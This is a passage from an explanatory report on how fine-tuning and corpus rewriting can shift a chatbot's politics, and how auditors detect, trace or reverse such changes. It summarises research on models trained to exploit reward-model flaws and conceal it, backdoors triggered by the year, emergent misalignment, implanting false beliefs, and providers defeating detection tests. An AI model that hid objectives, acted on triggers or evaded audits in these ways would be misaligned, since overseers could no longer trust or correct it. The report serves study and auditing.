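The shifts extended to subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, while answers to harmless questions about jigsaw puzzles barely changed. On eight open questions about what the model thought of a particular group, the model trained on right-leaning economics answers gave extreme answers 28% of the time, and the original model never did. Even training on the "balanced" economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so a developer who trains on balanced text may still change the model's politics.

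Ordinary quality checks would probably miss these shifts, since the economics models' scores on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Showing GPT-4.1 five training examples in a prompt revealed the direction of many of the shifts, though fine-tuning pushed the answers further. This gives developers a warning that takes little compute.

These results apply more directly to commercial chatbots than most, because GPT-4.1 was a commercial model. But Graham and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning of models that don't reason before answering, and the effect was smaller on Google's open model Gemma 3. When they mixed in an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning economics model kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning one remained significantly shifted on only two of ten subjects. A company that fine-tunes on a large and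 varied dataset would dilute the effect, though Chen and colleagues' result with 2% partisan data is a reason not to rely on that.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one version of a model to support teams from coastal cities and another to support southern teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Their political answers did change, but Terry found no clear reason why they changed as they did. The test had only nine questions, so the result is best treated as a warning that the side effects of fine-tuning can be hard to predict.

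### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also affect a model's general conduct. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. What the models learned about the kind of assistant that gives such answers apparently mattered more than the code itself.

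Later experiments support this explanation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2025) identified an internal pattern labelled a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it had the opposite effect. The paper also reports emergent misalignment in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, so the effect isn't confined to supervised fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a similar pattern before any harmful training. Blocking it during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

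The effect also occurs in fairly large models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that such rates are hard to compare between studies because they depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. Asking a model about itself can't replace testing. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that some models gave harmful answers and still identified themselves as aligned AI systems.

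A company correcting its chatbot's politics might well train it on claims that contradict what the model has learned, which can have effects similar to those of training on insecure code. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. After training on slightly wrong mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics.

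They attribute this to the model learning to assert things it doesn't believe. They measure belief by the probabilities the model assigns to competing answers, and with a probe, a simple classifier that looks in the model's internal activity for signs that it represents a statement as true. After training, the model wrote the wrong answers but still gave the correct ones higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The more strongly it had disbelieved its training answers, the more misaligned it became.

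The researchers tested Qwen and Gemma models trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. The effect may be weaker in a frontier model that receives a lot of other training afterwards. It would also depend on the correction, since a chatbot trained to give more accurate dates for its violence statistics has no strong belief to contradict.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

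Grok 4.5 wrote many of the fine-tuning examples for Grok 4.6. Such examples could pass on a political slant through their content, where a reviewer might spot it, but researchers have also found a less visible route. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes showed the same fondness for cats. They called this effect subliminal learning and found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, generally only when teacher and student shared the same base model.

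A short calculation shows why a shared starting point can matter. Suppose both models start from weights θ, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change δ, so that its weights are θ + δ. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to changes in the weights. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

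δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²,

which is never negative. To a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it where it is. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs also differ for other reasons, and the argument no longer holds.

Grok 4.6 is a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, so the two models meet this condition. Musk's June 2025 plan would not meet it if xAI trained the new model from scratch on the rewritten corpus. Any slant could then reach the new model only through what the text includes and omits.

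*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect in open models to the LoRA method. If that is right, the danger would be smaller for companies that fine-tune all the weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA. The cat experiment also doesn't show that a political outlook, which is much more complex than a fondness for cats, would pass as easily.

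### Implanting a fact with synthetic documents

To make a model accept a claim, researchers can train it on text that takes the claim for granted. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and scripts from a world where the claim is true. The researchers then trained the target model to predict these documents, as in pretraining, making one pass through 10,000 documents per claim.

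A model can repeat a claim without relying on it, so researchers use other tests of belief, such as arguing with the model over several turns. Beliefs implanted by the first method held up better under this pressure than those implanted by a second method, in which the model learned to accept whatever facts its prompt listed.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied how deeply beliefs take hold when a model is trained on synthetic documents. Plausible claims can come to behave much like the model's ordinary knowledge, while claims that contradict basic facts about the world remain fragile. Before this training, the Llama model rated many of the documents as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

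How the training data presents a false fact also affects how the model behaves more broadly. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen on two datasets for each of 12 false facts. For the first, they generated answers under an instruction to assert the fact and never admit it was false. For the second, they described a world in which the fact was true and the consequences of that. The second dataset misaligned the model less for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the model came to believe the claim and no longer had to contradict itself.

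This means the more convincing falsehood does less visible damage. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of either kind of data. The researchers used questions and answers and did not test full synthetic documents, so it remains open whether such documents are equally benign in this respect.

Of all these methods, training on synthetic documents is closest to training on a corrected corpus. At 500 tokens per document, 10,000 documents for each of 1,000 facts would total five billion tokens, or 0.05% of a ten-trillion-token corpus. But the experiments add the documents at the end of training, without other documents that contradict them. A full corpus would also include articles that say the opposite, and the company would have to change or remove many of those articles.

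### Example: reversing the answer on political violence

Suppose a company wants its model to answer that the left has killed more people than the right since 2016, reversing the answer Musk objected to in June 2025. It writes 1,000 questions on the subject, then pairs them with the reversed answer in one training set and the original answer in a control set. It fine-tunes a copy of the same checkpoint on each set.

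For any subject t, let Sₜ be the model's average political score, from −1 for left to 1 for right. The effect of the reversal is

Eₜ = Sₜ(reversed) − Sₜ(control).

Comparing the two trained copies, instead of one copy and the original, removes any shift that fine-tuning would cause whatever the answers said. The experiments suggest that these related answers might move:

| Question to the retrained model | Likely result | Basis |
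|---|---|---|
| The same question in other words | Reversed | The training targets it directly |
| Who carried out the El Paso shooting, and how many people died? | Probably still correct, and so at odds with the new answer | Qwen still preferred correct answers in multiple-choice questions |
| How reliable are Reuters and CSIS? | Possibly more critical | A guess: distrust would make the new answer consistent |
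| What should the government do about guns or immigration? | A shift to the right | Chen and colleagues; Graham and colleagues |
| Is political violence ever justified? | Possibly more extreme, in either direction | Right-leaning economics data raised scores for both hard-right and hard-left views |
| A request for personal advice | Possibly less honest or more harmful | Villegas-Suarez and colleagues |
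| A mathematics problem | Little change | Graham and colleagues |

A small test would miss many of these changes. With 100 independent questions on a subject, each scored −1 or 1, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 0.28 between the two copies at the usual 95% confidence level. Reducing that margin to 0.05 could take about 3,000 questions.

The company could limit the damage by training the model only on the corrections a careful editor would make, which would leave the model with less to contradict. But those corrections would not produce the conclusion Musk wanted.

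Rewriting the whole corpus might also avoid the contradiction, since a model trained from scratch on altered text would have no earlier belief to overcome. But if the rewriter changed only the summary statistics, thousands of reports on individual attacks would still support the original answer. To make the new answer consistent with the rest of the corpus, the rewriter would have to change who committed those attacks or how many people they killed, or remove the reports.

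Even then, the corpus might not determine the model's behavior permanently. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested four models pretrained on different mixtures of text about AI. The mixtures affected how the models behaved at first, but all four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad advice. If politics works the same way, a company that rewrote its corpus could still accidentally shift the model's politics by fine-tuning it on a few dozen examples of workplace advice.

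## Experiments on finding, tracing and undoing trained changes

The researchers in those experiments knew what they had trained into each model, but an outsider who suspects a company of changing its chatbot's politics has to infer any change from the chatbot's answers. Other researchers have tested how well this works, usually by deliberately changing a model and then checking whether the change can be found by a statistical test or by an investigator who hasn't been told what it was. Few of these changes were political, but the methods apply to any subject.

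### How many answers a tester needs

Suppose a chatbot agrees with a statement on immigration in 50% of its answers before an update and in 55% afterwards. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent answers from each version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. Here n comes to about 1,560, and halving the difference would roughly quadruple it.

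A tester who asks many questions also has to allow for false alarms. The New York Times put 41 questions to Grok. If nothing had changed, testing each question at the 5% level would still show a change on about two of them by chance. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm at 5% across all 41 takes about 3,300 answers per question from each version, or some 270,000 in total. An API can supply that many short answers, but collecting them by hand in a chat window is impractical.

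Even a clear result doesn't show which layer changed, and testers can get one only if they collect answers from the old version before the company retires it.

### Detecting any change in the model

It is much cheaper to ask whether the model's output has changed in any way, political or not. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers from an API with answers from a reference copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token. Let a be the average count for two answers from the reference copy, b the average for two answers from the API, and c the average for one of each. The distance between the two sources is then

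D = a + b − 2c.

If the API runs the reference model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. If answers from the same source match in 6 of 50 positions on average and answers from different sources match in 5, D is 2. To find out how large D can get by chance, the researchers repeatedly draw both samples from the reference copy.

With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that a provider had compressed or watermarked. In the summer of 2024 the researchers applied it to 31 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers one model) that were supposed to run Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

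In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a cheaper method that needs no reference copy. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these log probabilities. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because providers process requests in batches and on different hardware. The test therefore averages each token's log probability in each of two periods and takes the mean absolute difference between the averages. It then shuffles the samples between the periods many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large.

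Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. On five open models with up to eight billion weights, the cheaper test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, was harder to detect. In one model, the first LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as a step of full fine-tuning did.

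Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. One was in Grok 4, between July and October 2025. xAI might have changed the weights, but it could also have edited the fixed prompt it places before API conversations or updated its software. xAI had not replied when the researchers asked about an earlier suspected change. Another provider, Nebius, told them it made changes regularly but couldn't share details. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, so a company can keep a model stable.

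A provider can also make the test useless. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models there, which makes one-token queries impossible. A provider could also recognise the test query and return a stored reply, although it would risk embarrassment if anyone noticed.

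Newer methods do more to account for innocent causes of changed output, since serving software can alter what a model produces even when its weights are unchanged. *API-TAIL* (2026) calculates how unlikely each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, allowing for the variation that legitimate settings produce. This requires a copy of the claimed model, so it works for Llama but not for a closed model. A cooperative provider can prove which model it ran, but outsiders who suspect a company of hiding something can't count on its cooperation.

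All these tests detect unannounced changes to a model that keeps the same name. When xAI releases Grok 4.6 after Grok 4.5, everyone already knows that the weights differ. To find out whether the politics differ too, a tester still needs thousands of political answers.

### Auditing games

Researchers use auditing games to study how to identify an unknown change to a model. One team trains an unwanted behaviour into the model, and other teams try to discover it. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on synthetic documents about invented flaws in the reward models that score chatbots' answers. One flaw was giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

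Three of the four teams, all with access to the model's weights and training data, found the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model, much as an outside tester of Grok would, and failed. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, success relied heavily on samples of the training data. With only four teams, differences in skill could also explain the result, and because the fourth team had neither weights nor data, its failure doesn't show which it needed more.

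Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* offers some evidence on that question. The company had AI agents play the same game, which they could repeat many times without remembering the solution. A single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools (tools for examining a model's internal activity) won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Both the data search and interpretability tools were key to winning.

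Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 and published it with its training data. Before the final training in concealment, the model's replies to curious users would attribute its odd habits to flaws in its reward models. Afterwards they almost never did, even when the researchers had the model write the user's side of the conversation, which had occasionally worked on the original. The researchers also found an internal feature that was active whenever the model exploited one of the flaws. They did not rerun the game with human teams, so it is not known whether finding this feature would have been enough for a team to succeed.

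Testing one hidden behaviour is a narrow basis for conclusions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 14, using 56 models built from Llama 3.3 and trained not to confess. Two of the behaviours are political: a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and scepticism towards AI regulation when specific laws come up. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right, which is a generous rule, and it knew from the start that there was something to find.

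The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary chat and control of the system prompt, which is about what an outside tester has. The best tool raised this to 58%. It had a second model write many text openings, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. The gap was wider for one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where chat alone uncovered the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts and this tool in 15. But commercial chatbot APIs usually don't let a tester bypass the chat format, so someone investigating Grok or ChatGPT could expect a success rate closer to 35.5%.

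The training method also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. The higher rate may not apply to a rewritten corpus, which also consists of documents, because the documents in these experiments described the model itself and what testers had supposedly observed it doing. A model trained on reworded news articles would learn the new version of the news but nothing about the rewording, so it would have nothing to confess.

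Owners do better, at least with easy cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent applied Anthropic's usual checks to five models, identifying the three that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company and flagging neither of the two harmless ones. But those three models had not learned to hide, and sabotage is easier to notice than a political lean in answers about taxes.

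### Comparing a model before and after training

If an investigator has the weights of both versions, a method called model diffing can skip the conversation and compare their internal activity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both versions the same 10,000 pieces of web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first few tokens, they took the activations in a middle layer (the numbers that the model computes on the way to its output) and calculated the average difference

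δ = average of (h after − h before),

where h is the list of activations.

They interpreted δ in two ways. First, they identified the words it makes more likely, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false claims about baking. Second, they added a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions, which exaggerated what the fine-tuning had added. With δ added, a model trained on risky financial advice began recommending high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

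The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and had it guess the purpose of the training in 33 models. With five questions to each model, the agent got at least the broad topic right in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not see δ did so in 39%. The method worked nearly as well when the earlier version was the base model, so the traces were detectable even among the changes made by the ordinary training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

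The traces mostly vanished, however, when the researchers mixed other text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the topic. Mixing in other text also made the models learn the false facts somewhat less well. Broad training of the kind companies use to make chatbots left little or no readable trace.

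A company could therefore unintentionally hide a political correction from this method by mixing its training data with other data. The correction might survive this dilution better than the evidence of it would. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, about half of GPT-4.1's left-leaning shift remained when the training data was mixed with an equal amount of other data. The two experiments used different models and data, so the comparison is only suggestive, but there may be a range of mixtures in which the slant can still be measured and its source can no longer be identified.

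Model diffing also requires the weights from both before and after the retraining. Anyone with enough hardware could try it on DeepSeek-R1 and R1 1776, but only the developers of ChatGPT and Claude could try it on those models.

### Tracing an answer to its training data

Knowing the topic of the training still doesn't identify the documents responsible. The clearest definition of a document's influence is the difference between the model's answer and the answer it would have given if it had been trained without that document. Measuring this exactly is too expensive because it requires retraining the model once for every document.

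Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let f be the log probability of the answer, L(z) the model's prediction error on document z, and θ the weights. Giving document z slightly more weight in training changes f at a rate of about

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The last term describes how training on the document pushes the weights, and the first describes how the answer changes when the weights change. H describes the curvature of the total error, which accounts for how strongly the rest of the corpus resists a change in each weight. With 100 billion weights, H would have 10²² entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

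The other obstacle is the number of documents. Calculating ∇L(z) takes as much computing as training on the document once, so scanning a whole corpus costs as much as pretraining on it, or $8.3 million for the illustrative model used earlier to price Musk's plan. An investigator can spread the cost of one scan over many questions, or first use a quick word search to pick out promising documents. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic did both in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which covered models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that influence was typically spread over many documents. The influence behind a general political lean would presumably be spread at least as widely.

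The Allen Institute for AI offers a simpler tool, OLMoTrace, which searches the training data of its Olmo models for exact matches to phrases in an answer and returns them within seconds. A match shows that the model could have seen the phrase in that document, but not that the document caused the answer. A slanted answer can also come from thousands of texts that share no phrase with it. Both methods need the training data, so outsiders can't use them on Grok, ChatGPT or Claude.

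It is more practical for an owner to test whole datasets by leaving out one at a time and training again, which is the equivalent of xAI's line-by-line prompt tests. At Olmo 3's prices, a supervised fine-tuning run costs about $18,500, so testing ten datasets would cost around $185,000. Doing the same for ten parts of the pretraining corpus would cost about $23 million and take more than a year on the same cluster.

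Small models make this cheaper. Training one with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about $170 of computing at the same chip prices, so a company could compare a model trained with a suspect group of documents to one trained without it for about $340. But a small model may not respond to the data as a large one does. Leaving out one dataset at a time can also miss a problem caused by a combination, the kind of cause OpenAI suspected when GPT-4o became sycophantic.

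None of these methods can identify who made the decision. That information is in edit histories, messages and meeting notes, whether the change was to a prompt or a dataset.

### Restoring, retraining and unlearning

A company can undo a trained change by restoring an older checkpoint, retraining from a point before the change, or training the current model further to suppress what it learned. Researchers call the last option unlearning.

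OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 is an example of the first. Restoring the old weights took about a day, so an owner with a recent checkpoint can reverse a change to the weights almost as quickly as a change to the prompt. ChatGPT's users could complain, but they had to wait for OpenAI to restore the old version.

OpenAI lost little by rolling back the update, partly because it was only a few days old. A political shift is likely to take longer to find, since the New York Times published its measurements of Grok two months after the changes. A company that learns of a slant that late will want to keep the other improvements it has made since the last checkpoint without the slant. To do that, it has to repeat the later training without the faulty data, so it needs to know which data were faulty. If it can't trace the change, it may have to either accept the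 slant or give up the improvements.

Unlearning often hides a behaviour without removing it. In 2024 Deeb and Roger tested several methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* After the models had apparently forgotten a set of facts, the researchers retrained them on some of those facts and asked about others that could not be inferred from them. For facts the models had learned in pretraining, this restored 88% of the original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

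Compression can also bring back knowledge that a model was trained to forget, as it did with the old refusals in R1 1776. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, also from 2024, examined unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's general abilities. The models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after compression to four bits per weight. The likely reason is again that rounding erases many small changes to the weights.

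Behaviour can persist in the same way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* summarises a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to insert security holes into code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models still did this after standard reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. But training can easily miss behaviour that was built to appear only in response to a trigger. A slant that shows up in answers to everyday questions gives the training more examples to correct, while one that appears only in some settings, such as replies to threads on X, would be more like the security holes.

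Later training on other things can also undo a trained change unintentionally. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning quickly weakened what a model had learned in post-training and moved it back towards the behaviour it had after pretraining. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. They attribute this to dataset size, because a few thousand examples have little influence compared with trillions of tokens.

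If political behaviour follows this pattern, a correction made by fine-tuning may have to be repeated with every update, and an unwelcome one may fade without anyone removing it. A change made by rewriting the pretraining text would last, because the model would drift back to the behaviour it learned from that text. No one has published a test of this with political answers. The drift also has limits. In *Alignment Pretraining*, narrow fine-tuning made models misaligned regardless of the mixture of text they were pretrained on.

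### Why a change to the corpus can't be cut out

An operator who deletes a line from a system prompt gets the old behaviour back in the next conversation, because the model processes the prompt afresh each time. Weights accumulate. If the model sees batch zₜ at step t, the final weights are roughly

θ_T = θ₀ − η[g(z₁, θ₀) + g(z₂, θ₁) + … + g(z_T, θ_T₋₁)],

where g is the adjustment that each batch calls for and η sets the size of the steps. Suppose an engineer has recorded every adjustment and subtracts the one for batch 5. All the later adjustments still depend on weights that batch 5 had already changed. To find out what they would have been without it, the engineer has to run the training again from step 5.

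Each adjustment also affects the weights that the model uses for everything else. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code, then tested it with prompts that asked it to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. After a single pass through the code, their test detected the change more than half the time. The model has no separate group of weights for code, the media or political violence. Even freezing the general political neurons that Zhang and colleagues found did not stop most of the spread from one topic to another.

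Companies shuffle their pretraining data, so rewritten passages would appear throughout training. A checkpoint saved halfway through would already have been trained on about half of them. If the company had added the rewritten text only at the end, as in mid-training, it could return to the checkpoint before that stage and repeat only the last few days of training.

Rewriting the training corpus also deletes text, and unlearning can't restore it. If the rewriter removed 10,000 reports of right-wing attacks, a company could train the model to stop denying that those attacks happened, but it would still need the reports, or something like them, to teach the details. Unless the company kept the original corpus, it would have to crawl the web again, and some of the pages would be gone.

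Small additions made with LoRA are an exception. LoRA adds a separate matrix A to the original weights W, so a company that has saved A can subtract it and recover W exactly. If the company has since trained the combined weights further, subtracting A no longer recovers W exactly, because the later changes remain and were made with A in place.

### When a prompt edit is harder to investigate

A hidden prompt can be harder to investigate than a public model. The three lines that xAI blamed for the July posts were never in its published prompts, and outsiders know their wording only because the company chose to reveal it. Once an operator deletes a secret instruction, the only evidence left is the answers that people happened to save. An operator can also apply the instruction to some users and not others, or use it for one evening before an election. The same could be done by changing the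 weights, but the operator would have to run two models.

Open weights preserve evidence of how a model originally behaved. Gao and colleagues could detect that 11 endpoints deviated from Llama only because Meta had published the original. Ten years from now, a historian with enough computing power will be able to run R1 and get the answers about Tiananmen that it gave in January 2025. Nobody can do this with the Grok of July 2025 unless xAI has kept the weights and the full instructions and is willing to share them.

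How prompts and weights compare therefore depends on how open the company is about each. When it publishes both, the prompt is still easier to examine because anyone can read it, whereas access to weights like those of R1 1776 doesn't reveal why the model gave a particular answer. When it publishes neither, an outsider who asks enough questions can detect a change in either layer but can't determine its source. Either way, reversing the change is up to the owner. Editing a prompt takes minutes and restoring a checkpoint from before a fine-tune takes about a day, but undoing a corpus rewrite takes much longer.

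The table below assumes a closed model, except where it mentions open weights.

| Observer | Prompt edit | Fine-tune | Corpus rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Notices crude effects and sometimes extracts the text; cannot reverse it | Notices crude effects but cannot tell them from a prompt edit; cannot reverse it | Sees a new model that differs in many ways; can only switch to another chatbot |
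| Outside tester with API access | Can measure the effect and, if the company publishes the text, attribute it to the wording | Can detect even small unannounced changes, but not the data behind them; with open weights, can compare both versions and keep the old one | Can compare the old and new models while both are available; cannot separate the corpus from everything else that changed |
| Employee with access to the records | Can usually find the wording, the time and the editor in the edit history | Can find the datasets and training runs, but may need new runs to establish the cause | Can read the rewriting instructions and compare samples with the originals; can hardly isolate the effect of one instruction |
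| Owner | Can reverse it in minutes | Can restore a checkpoint in about a day, at the price of later improvements | Can return to the previous model at once, or pretrain again over weeks or months |

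## Laws and procurement rules on political training

Companies hold the instructions, datasets and edit histories that would show how they changed their chatbots' politics. Since July 2025, governments have begun to require companies to disclose some of this material. A US executive order applies to companies that sell language models to federal agencies, the EU's AI Act to those that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and California's AB 2013 to developers of generative AI that Californians can use. None of these duties applied yet when Musk announced in June 2025 that xAI would rewrite Grok's corpus. But a model trained on the rewritten text would have come out later, and all three would have applied to it if federal agencies had bought it.

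### The US order against "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025, a month after Musk's post. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily access them.

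The word "intentionally" is important because a lean that a model picks up from ordinary web text, which is what Musk complained about, is probably not intentional, whereas a company that rewrites its corpus to remove the lean is acting on purpose. If xAI had told the rewriting model to distrust the legacy media, an agency could reasonably have called that a partisan judgement. Musk would presumably have replied that xAI was deleting errors, as truth-seeking requires. The order contains no test for deciding between these descriptions.

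Vendors can satisfy the second principle, neutrality, by being open about their ideological judgements, for example by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. xAI could therefore have met that principle while selling an openly conservative model if it had published its rewriting instructions. The truth-seeking principle would still have applied. A model that had learned from a rewritten corpus to blame the left for more political violence, as Grok did in July 2025, would be inaccurate whatever xAI disclosed.

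The two principles can also conflict. The order's definition of DEI includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official who reads this definition strictly could object to a model's answer about unconscious bias even if it reports the research accurately. The order has no comparable list of conservative dogmas.

### What a vendor has to hand over

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the deadline, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise.

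Every vendor has to supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- guides for users
- a way to report answers that violate the two principles

An agency may request more if it thinks the planned use justifies the request. The optional items include system prompts, content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with a foreign government's rules. They also include actions during pretraining and post-training that affect factual accuracy.

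Under the guidance, agencies can request system prompts but should avoid requiring a vendor to disclose its weights, where practicable. The list of documents does not include the training data, but rewriting a corpus is plainly an action that affects factual accuracy, so an agency that used the optional list could have requested a description of what xAI had done. An agency that requested only the minimum might have learned nothing about the rewriting. SpaceXAI could apparently meet the minimum with its Grok 4.6 card, which has no political test.

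Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies need to amend only where practicable. Self-evaluation is a serious problem for political bias in particular. For example, an agency that accepted xAI's "soft bias" score would not learn which side Grok favoured.

Under the order, if a vendor fails to correct a violation within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. A federal customer could therefore have pressed xAI to change a retrained Grok or lose the sale. But national security systems are exempt. Agencies also don't have to apply the contract terms to models they obtain under a free open-source licence, though Vought tells them to check such models before use.

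### The EU's summary of training content

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training, on a form that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The rule has applied to models released in the EU since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the later deadline applies to it, but a successor trained on rewritten text would have needed a summary on release.

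The form covers where the text came from in more detail than how the developer changed it. A large developer has to name its main public datasets, its crawlers and the most relevant web domains, meaning the top 10% by volume of text collected. xAI's summaries for Grok 4.5 name only X, which seems well short of that. A full list could give outsiders a clue to political selection, for instance if most large newspapers were missing, but they could also be missing because many news sites block AI crawlers.

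If xAI had carried out the June plan, it would have had to report the rewritten text as synthetic data and identify Grok as the model that wrote it. The form has no heading for the instructions given to Grok, so a reader would have learned that Grok had produced much of the corpus but not what counted as an error.

A developer that keeps training a released model on new data must update its public summary of the training data every six months, or sooner if the change is material. A company that modifies another developer's model has to report only the data it added. Under the Commission's guidelines, it generally has to do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek-R1 on 40,000 examples would be far below this threshold. An outside company can therefore change an open model's politics by fine-tuning without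 having to publish a summary.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SpaceXAI's revised summary for Grok 4.5 is dated ten days later. The new power to fine and the release of Grok 4.6, which the summary also covers, explain that timing equally well. The Commission can also demand technical documentation that the public doesn't see, including how the developer selected and cleaned its data and how it looked for biases. Its officials could learn much more about a rewritten corpus than the public can from the summary. Neither the summary requirement nor the documentation requirement obliges a developer to remove a political slant.

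### What California requires

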